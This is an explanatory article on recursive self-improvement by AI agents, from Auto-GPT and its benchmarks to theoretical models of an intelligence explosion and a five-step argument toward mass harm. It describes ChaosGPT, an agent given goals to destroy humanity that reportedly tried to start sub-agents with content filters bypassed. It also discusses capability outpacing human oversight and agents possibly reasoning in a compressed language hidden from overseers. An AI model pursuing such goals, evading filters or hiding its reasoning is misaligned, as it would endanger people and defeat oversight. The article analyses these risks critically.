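# Recursive self-improvement by AI agents, from Auto-GPT to 2026, and the risk of mass harm

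## How models prompt and train themselves, and the steps from there to mass harm

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which each improvement to an AI system makes it better at producing further improvements. The idea goes back at least to I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 about machines that design better machines, and it remained theoretical for half a century. It reached a wider public in spring 2023, when Auto-GPT let a language model repeatedly write its own next instruction, and people asked whether a model in such a loop could teach itself to become dangerous. By late 2026 the question was about the AI companies' own models. These now do part of the work of building new models, though still under human supervision, according to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). Whether any of this could harm very large numbers of people depends on several separate claims, and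 evidence for one is often poor evidence for the next.

### Models, scaffolds and agents

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text. Given some writing, it produces a likely continuation, one fragment at a time. Answers, computer programs and commands to a computer are all text, so a model that predicts well enough can produce these too. The text that a person or program feeds into the model is called the prompt. The output depends on the prompt and on the model's weights, which are numbers that training sets through many small adjustments. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights, so explaining a mistake to a chatbot changes only the conversation.

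A model can process only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and by itself it carries nothing over from one call to the next. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a "stateless inference engine" that can act autonomously only when something persistent surrounds it. The scaffold, which some papers call a "harness", fills this role. It is ordinary software that feeds the model prompts, stores notes and carries out the model's commands. An agent is a language model plus a scaffold that lets it take a series of actions towards a goal.

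Ren and colleagues write the agent at time *t* as a pair, A_t = (θ_t, Σ_t), where θ is the weights and Σ is the scaffold, which includes prompts, memory, tools and control logic. They separately define a temporary state, X_t, which holds the intermediate plans and working notes for the current task and which the agent normally discards when the task ends. Specifying whether θ, Σ or only X changed clears up much of the confusion about "self-improving" agents.

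### One turn of each loop

Self-prompting is a loop in which a model's output becomes part of its next prompt, while its weights stay the same. Suppose a shopkeeper gives an agent a file of receipts and asks it to find the month with the highest umbrella sales. The scaffold writes a prompt containing the goal, a list of available commands and a request for a plan. The model returns a plan (open the file, add up umbrella sales by month, report the largest total) and a first command, a few lines of code that read the file. The model cannot run code, so the scaffold runs it and gets an error message because half the dates are in a different format. The scaffold then calls the model again with a prompt containing the goal, the plan, the failed command and the error message. This time the model is likely to write code that converts the dates first. The loop continues until the model outputs that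 the job is done or the scaffold reaches a limit on time or money.

*From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this cycle the ReAct loop, after a method that alternates reasoning and acting. The agent in the example went from failure to success without help, which resembles learning, but the error message had an effect only because it was in the prompt. If the shopkeeper starts a similar job tomorrow with a fresh prompt, the model may well make the same mistake, unless the scaffold saved a note.

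Self-training is a loop that filters or scores a model's own output and then uses it to change the model's weights. For example, a model might generate ten worked solutions to each of a few thousand arithmetic problems with known answers. A program checks the final answers and discards the solutions that got them wrong. A training run then adjusts the weights to make solutions like the remaining ones more probable, and the next round starts from the updated model. If that model can solve some problems that the previous one couldn't, the second round produces training examples that the first could not have produced.

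*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) recounts a 2022 method called STaR, which roughly works by scoring a model's attempts against known answers. Other researchers replaced the known answers with a majority vote among the model's own attempts. The choice of scorer matters because an answer key brings in information from outside the model, while a majority vote does not. If a model makes the same mistake in seven out of ten attempts, the vote will select that mistake over the correct solutions.

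### What a loop can change

Both loops change something, but at very different depths. With the umbrella job as the example, the possibilities look like this:

| What changes | Example | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The current answer | The model rewrites its code after the error message | Nothing, once the job ends |
| Stored notes and skills | The scaffold saves a warning about date formats, or a tested routine for converting them | Material that later jobs can retrieve |
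| The scaffold's code | The agent edits the program around the model so that it inspects every new file first | A different scaffold around the same model |
| The weights | A training run uses records of successful jobs | A different model |
| The procedure that proposes changes | The agent alters how it picks failures to learn from, or how it tests a proposed edit | A different source of all later changes |

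The improver is the part of a self-improving system that proposes changes, and improvement is recursive in the strict sense only if the improver itself changes. An agent can collect notes, or a model can go through many rounds of training, while the method that produces the gains stays as its designers left it. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a paper on self-improvement in robotics, counts a change as "meta-level" if it alters the improvement mechanism, such as its objective, update rule or criterion for selecting changes, and if the system keeps that alteration for later rounds. Running the existing mechanism again does not count, however large the gain. Yang (2026) makes the same distinction in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, a design proposal without experiments, and excludes repeating a fixed self-criticism prompt.

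The notation in *Self-Taught Optimizer* makes the distinction exact. An improver *I* is a program that takes a scoring function *u*, a solution *s* and a language model *L*, and returns what should be a better solution:

s′ = I(u, s, L)

Since the improver is itself a program, it can take the place of the solution:

I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L)

Here û scores an improver by how well it improves the solutions to a set of tasks. The old improver appears twice because it is improving itself, which makes the process recursive. Zelikman and colleagues decline to call their method full recursive self-improvement because the model *L* is the same in every round. People often called Auto-GPT self-improving, but it falls well short even of this method. It never changed its model's weights, and it kept whatever it gathered in notes and files outside the model.

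Getting better at a task can also make an agent better at improving itself. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two skills largely coincide for a coding agent that edits its own code, because a better programmer is also better at reprogramming itself. An agent that became better at writing poetry would get no such benefit. The paper's design therefore lets the agent edit the improvement procedure itself, though the underlying language model stays frozen, and the paper does not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement. A similar overlap can occur when a model's weights change. In SEAL, a self-training method described in the survey by Zhou and colleagues, a model writes its own training material and is rewarded according to how well the retrained model performs, so it learns to write better material. A change to the scaffold or the weights can therefore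 be recursive too, but only to the extent that it changes the procedure that produces later changes.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, classify AI systems on a scale from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It runs from self-modification, which need not improve anything, through "weak" recursive self-improvement, which stays within a fixed method, to the "strong" kind, which improves the capacity to improve. They place nearly all current systems at the weak level and judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong one.

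Many people use the term "recursive self-improvement" more loosely. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies it to any process in which AI assists AI research and development, leading to better AI that assists still more. The word "self" refers only to the structure of this process. According to Fortune, some leading companies count any feedback from AI into model development, while others count only full autonomy. In the looser sense, recursive self-improvement has been happening for years, since engineers already use one generation of models to write code for the next. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) recalls a working group of AI safety specialists who met to list the conditions for going ahead with it. They soon found that they had to settle whether it still counts when people carry out some of the steps.

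Inside an AI company, engineers and models work together to build better models. If each new model makes this combined workforce better at building the next one, the process is already recursive in the way that matters for speed, even though people still take part in every round. Evidence on recursive self-improvement can therefore come both from small experiments in which software edits itself and from the way AI companies work.

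### Mass harm and the five steps

Mass harm means harm to very large numbers of people, with no sharp lower boundary. It ranges from mass-casualty events to extinction or a lasting loss of human control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three outcomes at the upper end: the death of all humans; a collapse of civilisation that people may survive but from which no recovery is possible; and permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses its influence over the long-term course of events and any realistic way of regaining it, perhaps while living in material comfort. A disaster that killed millions but left the survivors able to rebuild would be mass harm but would not fit any of these three categories. A claim that AI could cause extinction therefore needs a much stronger argument than a claim that it could cause such a disaster.

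The case that self-improving agents could lead to mass harm has five steps:

1. Agents can improve the systems they run on.
2. The gains compound, so that each improvement makes further ones easier or larger.
3. The gains come faster than people can check them.
4. The resulting systems cause or enable mass harm.
5. Nobody stops this in time.

The first step is a claim about what AI systems can do, and much of this is ordinary engineering, such as writing code, running experiments and working for hours without supervision. Researchers measure this last ability by the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Conitzer tried the simplest case he could think of. As an ordinary user, he asked an AI system to train as large a language model from scratch as its environment allowed. It did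 so from that one prompt, and when he asked for improvements it tried and evaluated several, apparently with some success. The new model was far less capable than the system that made it, which is unsurprising given how little computing power an ordinary user gets. The trial is good evidence that a current system can carry out many of the necessary operations, but it provides very little evidence about whether such a system could build something better than itself.

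Self-improvement does not necessarily compound. An agent could improve itself repeatedly, but by less each time, until it stops improving. Conitzer allows for this outcome, which would leave somewhat better AI of the familiar kind. The opposite extreme is an intelligence explosion, in which recursive self-improvement accelerates until capability rises far beyond the human level in a short time. The existence of a self-improvement loop does not guarantee either outcome, partly because, as Zelikman and colleagues note, an improver that does better on ordinary tasks may be no better at improving itself.

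Step 3 is that the gains come faster than people can check them. Sienicki and Sienicki define a gap, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), between what AI systems can do that has serious consequences and what developers, governments and other institutions can do to understand, monitor and interrupt them. The gap widens whenever the first quantity grows faster than the second. They concede that neither quantity has an agreed unit of measurement, and a widening gap does not prove that control has failed, since the safeguards may have had margin to spare. But checking can also become a formality while people remain officially in charge. Conitzer draws an analogy with a judge who must decide on bail after an opaque AI system has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges already tend to defer to a simple system on familiar matters, people will presumably find it even harder to overrule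 a superhuman system that rates its successor as safe.

Rapid progress does not by itself hurt anyone, so the claim that it will lead to harm needs a separate argument. One route to harm is misalignment, in which a system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. Another is deliberate misuse. The risk from misuse depends on uplift, which is how much more a person or organisation achieves with AI than without it, and especially on whether AI lets people do great damage that they could not have done before. Careless deployment, whether from competitive pressure or poor management, can also do harm even when nobody has hostile intent.

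Finally, anyone making this argument has to explain why every defence fails. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish failing to interrupt a dangerous process from failing to recover from its effects. For extinction, they also require an explanation of why no one would survive or adapt, given that people live in many places and in very different circumstances.

Misuse can cause mass harm without the whole chain. If human engineers build a model that gives an attacker enough help to cause mass casualties, the harm can happen without gains compounding or coming too fast to check. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly observe that misuse can do severe harm through systems with little autonomy. Doubts about an intelligence explosion therefore do not remove this danger, though self-improvement could bring such models sooner and leave less time to prepare.

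It is easy in public argument to confuse "more likely" with "likely". The probability that all five steps happen is the probability of the first, times that of the second given the first, and so on. With invented figures, if each step has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole chain has a probability of about 3%. If each has a 90% chance, the total is about 59%. If new experiments made the first step practically certain in the 50% case, the total would double to about 6%. Mass harm by this route would then be twice as likely but still unlikely, although a 6% chance of human extinction would reasonably alarm most people.

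## Auto-GPT and ChaosGPT, the first self-prompting agents

Auto-GPT was a free program that ran a language model in a self-prompting loop, and for many people it was the first AI agent they had seen. Toran Bruce Richards, a developer in Edinburgh, uploaded it on 30 March 2023, according to Fortune (2023). It ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that month. The project's page, Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, describes it as chaining together a model's "thoughts" to "autonomously achieve whatever goal you set".

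Within a week the project had 44,000 stars (bookmarks) on GitHub, a code-sharing site, according to Xiao's *Auto-GPT Unmasked* (2023). A few days later VentureBeat put the count at 82,000, more than that of PyTorch, a standard tool for building neural networks. Stars reflect curiosity rather than use, and people who ran the program described much less impressive results.

### One step of Auto-GPT

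The user gave the agent a name, a role and up to five goals, which the scaffold inserted into an otherwise fixed prompt. Grootendorst's *Decoding Auto-GPT* divides the prompt into six parts: the role and goals, constraints, commands, resources, instructions for self-evaluation, and the reply format. A developer who worked through the loop by hand posted the full prompt in *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*. Under the constraints, the model was limited to 4,000 words of short-term memory, was to save important information to files, and could not get help from the user. The twenty commands included searching the web, reading and writing files, running Python code, starting other agents, sending a tweet and ending the task.

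The model had to reply in JSON, a strict text format that ordinary software can read. Each reply began with the model's "thoughts" (a statement of the situation, the reasoning, a plan, a self-criticism and a summary for the user) and ended with a single command and its inputs. The scaffold carried out the command, saved the result and called the model again. Putting the reasoning first helped because a model produces text in order, so it could use the reasoning when writing the command. The developer found that the prompt worked worse without the reasoning, but he wasn't convinced that the self-criticism was needed. The model wrote the criticism in the same reply as the plan, before the command had run, so it had no new information to draw on. In a sample step that Xiao printed, the criticism field contains only the word "None".

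The developer's test task was a short story about flowers. The model first planned to research the meanings of flowers, think up ideas, write the story, illustrate it and tweet it. It began with a web search, which returned a list of what different roses symbolise. It then started a second agent to think up stories, but the command had no field for the search results, so the second agent would have worked without them. Later, when the model had eight rated ideas, it wrote a program to pick the one with the highest rating. The developer thought this was pointless, since the model could have just named its choice. In his own replacement for Auto-GPT, he removed all calls between agents, which roughly halved the number of model calls.

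Auto-GPT also had a long-term memory, which stored text from earlier steps as lists of numbers, with similar numbers for passages with similar meanings. Before each new step, the scaffold looked up the stored passages closest to the current situation and pasted them into the prompt. Xiao considered the specialised database used for this excessive, because a task rarely produced more than a few thousand passages. A plain search through all of them took less than a second, while each call to GPT-4 took about ten seconds.

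By default the program stopped after every reply and waited for the user to approve the command. A setting called "continuous mode" removed this check. In his instructions, Richards advised against using it, calling it "potentially dangerous" and warning that the agent might run forever or do things the user would not usually authorise. The user could stop the agent by pressing Ctrl+C.

A few days after Auto-GPT appeared, the venture capitalist Yohei Nakajima released BabyAGI, a similar program built around a list of tasks. In each round the model carried out the first task, the scaffold stored the result, and further calls to the model added new tasks and sorted the list by priority. The scaffold kept this list from one round to the next, whereas Auto-GPT's plan was only text that the model rewrote at each step. Like Auto-GPT, BabyAGI did not change the model's weights, but GPT-4 wrote the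 program's code from Nakajima's idea.

### Loops, lost goals and cost

The most common complaint was that Auto-GPT repeated itself. Xiao cited users who left it running all night and found it still stuck in a loop. If a command produced nothing useful, the next prompt looked much like the last one, so the model was likely to issue much the same command. Xiao blamed the small set of commands and GPT-4's weakness at breaking a problem into parts. Other developers blamed the memory, which gave the model no dependable record of what it had already tried.

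The agents also drifted from their goals. One user who spent several days with both programs said they went off track even on jobs that seemed to suit a language model, such as writing blog posts from a list. In ordinary chats, the same user constantly gave hints and asked for rewrites, and had underestimated how much the results depended on those corrections. The memory store may have made the drift worse. Another commenter noted that it could add up to 2,500 tokens (fragments of words) of old text to a prompt, and suspected that the wrong memories would overwhelm the original instructions.

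Some results were false. When Will Knight, a journalist at *Wired*, asked Auto-GPT to find a public figure's email address, it failed to find the right one. An agent may also not detect that a command has failed and continue as if it had worked. The mistaken claim then goes into the next prompt, and later steps build on it.

Daniel Jeffries, a former chief information officer at the AI company Stability AI, told VentureBeat that Auto-GPT's reasoning failed 15–30% of the time. He didn't say how he arrived at the figure, or whether he meant single steps or whole tasks. If 15% of steps fail and none of the failures are corrected, about 20% of ten-step tasks will succeed, but only about 0.03% of fifty-step tasks. Real agents do better because the model sometimes corrects a mistake after seeing an error message. Still, compounding errors explain how a model that seemed fluent and sensible in conversation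 could be nearly useless when left alone.

Every step also cost money, since each one was a paid call to GPT-4. Xiao worked out an example for the version of GPT-4 with an 8,000-token context window, assuming that each step filled the window, with 80% going to the prompt and 20% to the reply. OpenAI charged $0.03 per thousand tokens of prompt and $0.06 per thousand tokens of reply, prices that Analytics India Magazine also gives:

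- prompt: 6,400 tokens × $0.03 per 1,000 = $0.192
- reply: 1,600 tokens × $0.06 per 1,000 = $0.096
- one step: $0.288
- fifty steps: $14.40

Xiao regarded fifty steps as normal for a small task. The total is close to a maximum for that many steps, since early ones would not fill the context window. But an agent stuck in a loop for eight hours, at ten seconds a call, could make nearly 2,900 calls and run up a bill of about $830. Most disappointed users lost less. Analytics India Magazine quotes one, let down by the hype, who had "wasted $10 of API access", meaning paid use of OpenAI's models.

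Xiao also objected that Auto-GPT had no way to turn a successful series of steps into a routine it could reuse. Suppose a user pays $14.40 for Auto-GPT to find a Christmas recipe and then wants one for Thanksgiving. The same method should work with only the festival changed, but the user would have to pay for the whole process again. Gains from self-improvement can't compound in a system that keeps so little of what it has worked out.

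### Published tests

In *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (2023), Yang, Yue and He measured how much of the performance came from the model by running four language models in an Auto-GPT loop on two simulated environments. In WebShop, the agent had to buy a product that matched a description in every respect, including options and price. In ALFWorld, a text game, it had to do household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it on a countertop. For comparison, they included small models that other researchers had trained specifically for each environment by having them imitate demonstrations.

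| Model | WebShop, 50 tasks | ALFWorld, 134 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in the loop | 24% | 48.5% |
| Claude in the loop | 14% | 8.2% |
| GPT-3.5 in the loop | 12% | 7.5% |
| Vicuna in the loop | 0% | 0% |
| Small specialised model | 22.7% | 30.6% |

On ALFWorld, replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 raised the success rate more than sixfold. Vicuna, a weaker open-weight model, scored zero on WebShop because it couldn't produce replies in the required format. GPT-4's lead over the small specialised model on WebShop was less than one task in fifty, too small to show a real difference, although GPT-4 was limited to 20 steps and the small model to 100. When Yang and colleagues showed GPT-4 five suggestions from the small model before each decision, its WebShop score rose to 32%. By contrast, random suggestions cut GPT-3.5's score from 12% to 6%.

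The scaffold also affected performance. In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built a GPT-4 agent of the same name for the game Minecraft and compared it with their own version of AutoGPT, which used the same model. Voyager saved each working program in a skill library and used a separate call to the model to check whether a task had succeeded. AutoGPT took an average of 92 rounds to make its first wooden tool, and Voyager took 6. Both agents then had three attempts at each of four unfamiliar tasks in a new world. Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts and AutoGPT in none.

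When Wang and colleagues gave Auto-GPT Voyager's library, it succeeded in 4 of the 12. Voyager without its library still succeeded in 11, but generally took longer. The library helped, but most of the difference must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from the separate check. The comparison isn't entirely fair to Auto-GPT, because Richards had not designed it for Minecraft and the researchers had more reason to perfect their own system. Even so, it is good evidence that GPT-4 could do things it failed to do in Auto-GPT's loop. *AutoGen* (2023), which introduced a rival framework, likewise reports difficulty getting Auto-GPT to follow the rules of a set of web-browsing tasks.

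Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, one of whom worked at AutoGPT, published a broader test, *GAIA*, in November 2023. Its 466 questions are simple for people but take several steps, such as finding a particular clinical trial on an official website and reporting how many patients enrolled. The easiest questions took people about 6 minutes and the hardest about 17. People answered 92% correctly, and GPT-4 with plugins (add-on tools) answered 15%. *Eliza* (2025), a paper on a later agent system, lists GAIA scores for AutoGPT and plain GPT-4. On the easiest of the three levels, AutoGPT scored 15.1% and GPT-4 scored 9.7%. On the middle level, AutoGPT scored 0.6% and GPT-4 scored 1.9%, and both scored zero on the hardest. Averaged over the levels, AutoGPT's loop raised GPT-4's score from about 4% to about 5%.

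### ChaosGPT

Within two weeks of Auto-GPT's release, someone used it to create an agent called ChaosGPT and gave it five goals: to wipe out humanity, rule the world, spread chaos, manipulate people into obedience, and live forever. The agent reportedly searched the web for information on nuclear weapons, tried to start other agents with their content filters bypassed, and posted hostile tweets about humankind. It did no other known harm.

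The commands it could use partly explain why. A web search can find a description of a nuclear weapon but can't supply the weapon. To get any further, the agent would have needed a long plan with achievable intermediate steps and the ability to carry them out against people trying to stop it. GPT-4 in the same kind of loop failed at most online purchases. One sceptic who watched the ChaosGPT video thought it "meandered" around its objective without making meaningful progress, and that its planning was even worse than he had expected. Another commenter suspected that its creator was mainly trying to be entertaining. The evidence is a single demonstration by someone with an audience in mind, and nobody knows how much better a serious attempt would have done.

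ChaosGPT pursued the aim its user had typed in, so any harm it did would have been deliberate misuse, not misalignment. The harder worry is an agent that adopts a harmful subgoal to achieve a harmless goal. The traditional example is an AI system that makes paperclips and turns everything, including people, into raw material. Auto-GPT's users knew the example well, and many tested their agents by telling them to make paperclips. According to one second-hand account, one such agent recognised the danger and began researching AI safety instead. This is weak reassurance, because the model's training data presumably included a lot of text about paperclips and AI, and its developers had trained it to avoid harm. It might not have responded the same way to a less famous goal.

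### Alarm, caution and the predictions of 2023

One of the most alarmed responses came from Seth Herd, a researcher on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), in *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, published in April 2023. He conceded that the programs were limited and error-prone, but expected rapid progress because their developers had built them in days. He argued that breaking a problem into parts, reviewing the results and remembering past episodes are central to human thinking, so adding these abilities to a model would probably make it much more intelligent in effect. He predicted that the internet would be full of such agents within a year. Because anyone could run one and he believed attack was easier than defence, he thought preventing disaster would eventually require very strong global monitoring, including breaking all encryption.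 ChaosGPT gave him his first "visceral fear" of AI destroying humanity, although he judged it too stupid to get far.

Herd also saw grounds for hope, because these agents took their goals and wrote their plans in plain English, which might make them much easier to direct and inspect than researchers had expected. One reader replied that agents might find it more efficient to think in a compressed language of their own. The "thoughts" are also text that the model produces like any other, and they do not necessarily reveal what led to the command.

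Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, said that Auto-GPT had accomplished almost nothing, was harmless for now, and could fairly be called "overhyped" in the short term. He nevertheless welcomed it because it helped to avoid what he called an agent overhang. He argued that people were certain to turn language models into agents eventually. If they waited until the models were very powerful, the first real agents would be dangerous from the start, whereas starting with weak models would let the danger grow gradually and early accidents serve as warnings. The argument depends on people heeding the warnings, and Mowshowitz himself doubted that they would. He expected that evaluators would find alarming abilities in future models, and that companies would add some safeguards and release the models anyway.

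Mowshowitz's short-term predictions were largely accurate. He expected neither major accomplishments nor major incidents from the first agents, and there were none in 2023. He also thought that useful agents would have narrower jobs than Auto-GPT and more checking by people. He was too optimistic about repetition, which he had called easy enough to fix. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (December 2023) tested newer GPT-4 agents, and the researchers still needed a rule for ending a run when an agent kept repeating nearly identical commands. These agents could use some professional software and correct some errors, but they often made mistakes. Mowshowitz was also wrong to expect that by the end of 2023 agents would be roaming the internet with no way for people to shut them down; there is no well-documented case from that year. The same test results suggest that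 Herd's forecast of an internet full of agents within a year was premature, although the direction was right.

### Better models in the same loop

The AutoGPT project survived its early reputation. Its company raised $12 million in October 2023, and the software became a platform for building agents that automate workflows, close to the narrower use Mowshowitz had predicted. A snapshot in Ecosyste.ms' *AutoGPT* shows about 178,000 stars for the project. Much of the original design is now common. Current agents still alternate between reasoning and commands in a structured format, save notes to files, hand subtasks to other agents and, in many products, ask the user before doing anything risky.

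This design worked much better as the models improved. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested 14 models on 165 GAIA questions, using two general scaffolds. Claude Opus 4 had the best score, 64.8%, at a cost of about $4 a question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 64.2% for about 74 cents a question. The scaffold made almost no difference to GPT-4.1, which scored 50.3% in one and 49.7% in the other. These figures aren't strictly comparable with AutoGPT's 5%, because the answers to the questions were public and later models may have seen some of them in training. That could account for part of the rise, but probably not most of it.

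In 2023 the sceptic who had watched ChaosGPT argued that its failure was evidence against the whole approach of building agents from language models, because even a crude scaffold should have revealed any basic ability GPT-4 had to plan and act in the world. Another commenter disagreed. In his own experiments with using a model to run role-playing games, small changes in how the scaffold handled memory had made a large difference. The Minecraft results support the commenter's view, since the same model went from no successes to twelve in a better scaffold. The GAIA results show that even a correct verdict on GPT-4 would not have settled whether the approach could work. The sceptic had allowed that it might work with GPT-5 or later, and GPT-5 scored 62.8% on the leaderboard.

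Running an agent through more loops did little to make up for a weaker model. *Exploring Autonomous Agents* (2025) tested three frameworks that came after Auto-GPT and found that they completed about half of their tasks when running on GPT-4o mini, a small model. The success rate of one of them, TaskWeaver, was zero for the first two rounds of the loop, rose quickly between the third and the tenth, and then began to level off. This is evidence against any hope that an agent like Auto-GPT would keep getting more capable the longer it ran.

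There is little evidence from this period for step 1, the claim that agents can improve the systems they run on. Auto-GPT had commands for copying a code repository, improving code and running it, and observers pointed out that it could in principle rewrite its own program. No published test had it try this, and given its record on simpler tasks, it would probably have made the program worse. BabyAGI is slightly better evidence, because a model wrote the code of a working scaffold, though a person supplied the design. Voyager's skill library helped the agent finish later tasks faster, but the agent did not change the procedure the researchers had written for producing new skills.

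ChaosGPT is relevant to step 4, the claim that such systems cause or enable mass harm, mainly as evidence of how people will use them. In less than two weeks, someone had given a widely available agent the most destructive goal they could think of, even if only as a joke. The agent failed because it was incompetent, and that protection weakens as models improve. OpenAI could also have stopped it by cutting off its access to GPT-4. One of Herd's readers pointed out that no company can do this when users run a downloaded model on their own computers.

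## Theory: whether self-improvement accelerates or fades

Auto-GPT kept so little of what it worked out that its gains could not compound. The idea that a more capable machine's gains would compound is nearly sixty years older than Auto-GPT, and it is step 2 of the argument from self-improvement to mass harm. Nobody has yet watched an AI system improve itself over many generations, so the arguments for and against this step are mostly theoretical. Philosophers debated it first, and economists later used equations to make the disagreement more precise.

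### From Good's machine to Chalmers's premises

The mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes his conclusion that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Good's definition almost guarantees the machine's superior design ability, but it doesn't guarantee an explosion, because each successor might be only slightly better than the last or take much longer to build. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, object that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or if a shortage of something other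 than intelligence limits research.

Good's argument started with a machine already far more capable than people. From 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", wrote about a "seed AI", a system built to understand and modify its own program, which could start well below human ability and work its way up. In 2008 he argued that this differs from people improving their tools, because people's brains stay much the same, while an AI system that rewrites its own reasoning changes the reasoning it uses to make further improvements. He thought such a process would either fade quickly or accelerate sharply, because steady growth would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate.

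The economist Robin Hanson disputed this in a long series of blog posts, which he and Yudkowsky later collected as a book. Hanson expected progress to come from many small innovations in many organisations that copy and trade with one another, so one system working on itself would struggle to outpace everyone else combined. The book includes a 2013 report in which Yudkowsky treated self-improvement as an investment and asked what return a system gets from using its thinking to improve its thinking. One of his main pieces of evidence was that evolution kept enlarging our ancestors' brains, apparently without sharply diminishing returns. This is suggestive, but a human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and an intelligence explosion would need good returns over a much wider range.

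The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument its most careful form in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He used "AI" for a machine at the human level, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest human as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises were:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
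3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

He allowed centuries for "before long" and decades for "soon after", and made an exception for cases in which a disaster or a deliberate decision stops the process. For the first premise, he argued that evolution produced human intelligence without being intelligent, so engineers should eventually manage it too. The second premise depends on whether the method used to build the first human-level machine can be extended. Engineers can extend programming, for example, but parents can't adjust the process of having children to produce much more than human-level intelligence.

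The explosion depends on the third premise, which relies on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose a machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, and every successor does the same. After 100 generations, intelligence is nearly 14,000 times its starting level, if such a scale makes sense. But if the gain halves each time (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level.

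Chalmers defended the thesis by pointing to differences between people. He suggested that Turing was only modestly better at design than an average person in absolute terms, yet Turing could design a computer while the average person would design nothing important. This example covers a single step within the human range, where we already know that extra ability helps. The premise holds only if every later step brings similar gains.

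### Thorstad's objection and the replies

David Thorstad, another philosopher, argues against this assumption in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). His main objection is that good ideas become harder to find, because researchers tend to make the easy improvements first. In the best-known example, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips at the usual rate took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If AI is similar, a machine that is 10% better at research may face a problem that is 20% harder, and the gains will shrink.

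Thorstad also argues that a process with several necessary parts can go no faster than its slowest part, and that predictions of accelerating growth over many orders of magnitude need unusually strong evidence. As a warning sign, he points to fields such as chess, where exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains in performance.

The chess evidence is weaker than it looks because chess ratings are logarithmic, as the philosopher Toby Ord explains in his mathematical study *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). If a program's rating rises by the same number of points each year, its odds of beating a fixed opponent multiply by the same factor each year. Its progress is therefore linear in rating points but exponential in odds. Both are natural scales, and nobody has shown which one measures intelligence.

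Thorstad's main objection is harder to answer, but it covers only the rising difficulty of research, not growth in the research workforce. Chip density kept doubling for decades even though ideas were getting harder to find, because the industry kept hiring researchers. Unlike a better chip, better AI software can directly increase the number of researchers. If an improvement halves the computing power needed to run an AI researcher, the same computers can run twice as many. The outcome depends on whether this workforce grows fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of the work.

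### The growth equation

Ord starts from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the level of AI software, which we can think of as the amount of AI work a company gets from a given computer. Let L be the research workforce. Then

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

The left side is the rate at which software improves, and δ is a constant measuring each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ measures returns to research effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is lower, progress less than doubles because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find.

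Now let AI do all the research. The workforce is the available computing power, C, times the efficiency of the software, so L = C·A. With C held constant, the equation becomes

dA/dt = θ · A^(1+λ−β), where θ = δ · C^λ

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, θ · A^(λ−β). When the software doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and the greater difficulty of finding new ideas divides it by 2^β. Growth therefore accelerates only if λ is larger than β, meaning λ/β exceeds 1.

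If β is 1, each doubling of A takes about 13% less time than the one before when λ is 1.2, and about 15% more when λ is 0.8.

| λ/β | Time for the tenth doubling | Total time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 42 months | 20.2 years |

In the first case, the doubling times in years (1, 0.87, 0.76, 0.66 and so on) add up to 1/(1 − 2^(−0.2)), or about 7.7. A would double infinitely many times in those 7.7 years, and the formula gives no value for A after that. In the third case, A still grows without limit, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling.

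The λ of 1.2 stands for the ratio of λ to β. Economists usually assume that λ itself is at most 1, because extra researchers get in each other's way, but a λ of 0.6 with a β of 0.5 gives the same ratio and also produces acceleration. The exact shrinkage per doubling depends on the scale used to measure A.

Growth starts at a speed set by θ, then speeds up or slows down depending on the ratio. Suppose that replacing human researchers with AI immediately made research ten times faster. The first doubling would then take 1.2 months, and with a ratio of 1.2 the infinite series of doublings would take about nine months. With a ratio of 0.8, progress would fade as before, but the first ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, would still take only two years. Even a process that doesn't accelerate can therefore go too fast for people to check, which is step 3 of the argument.

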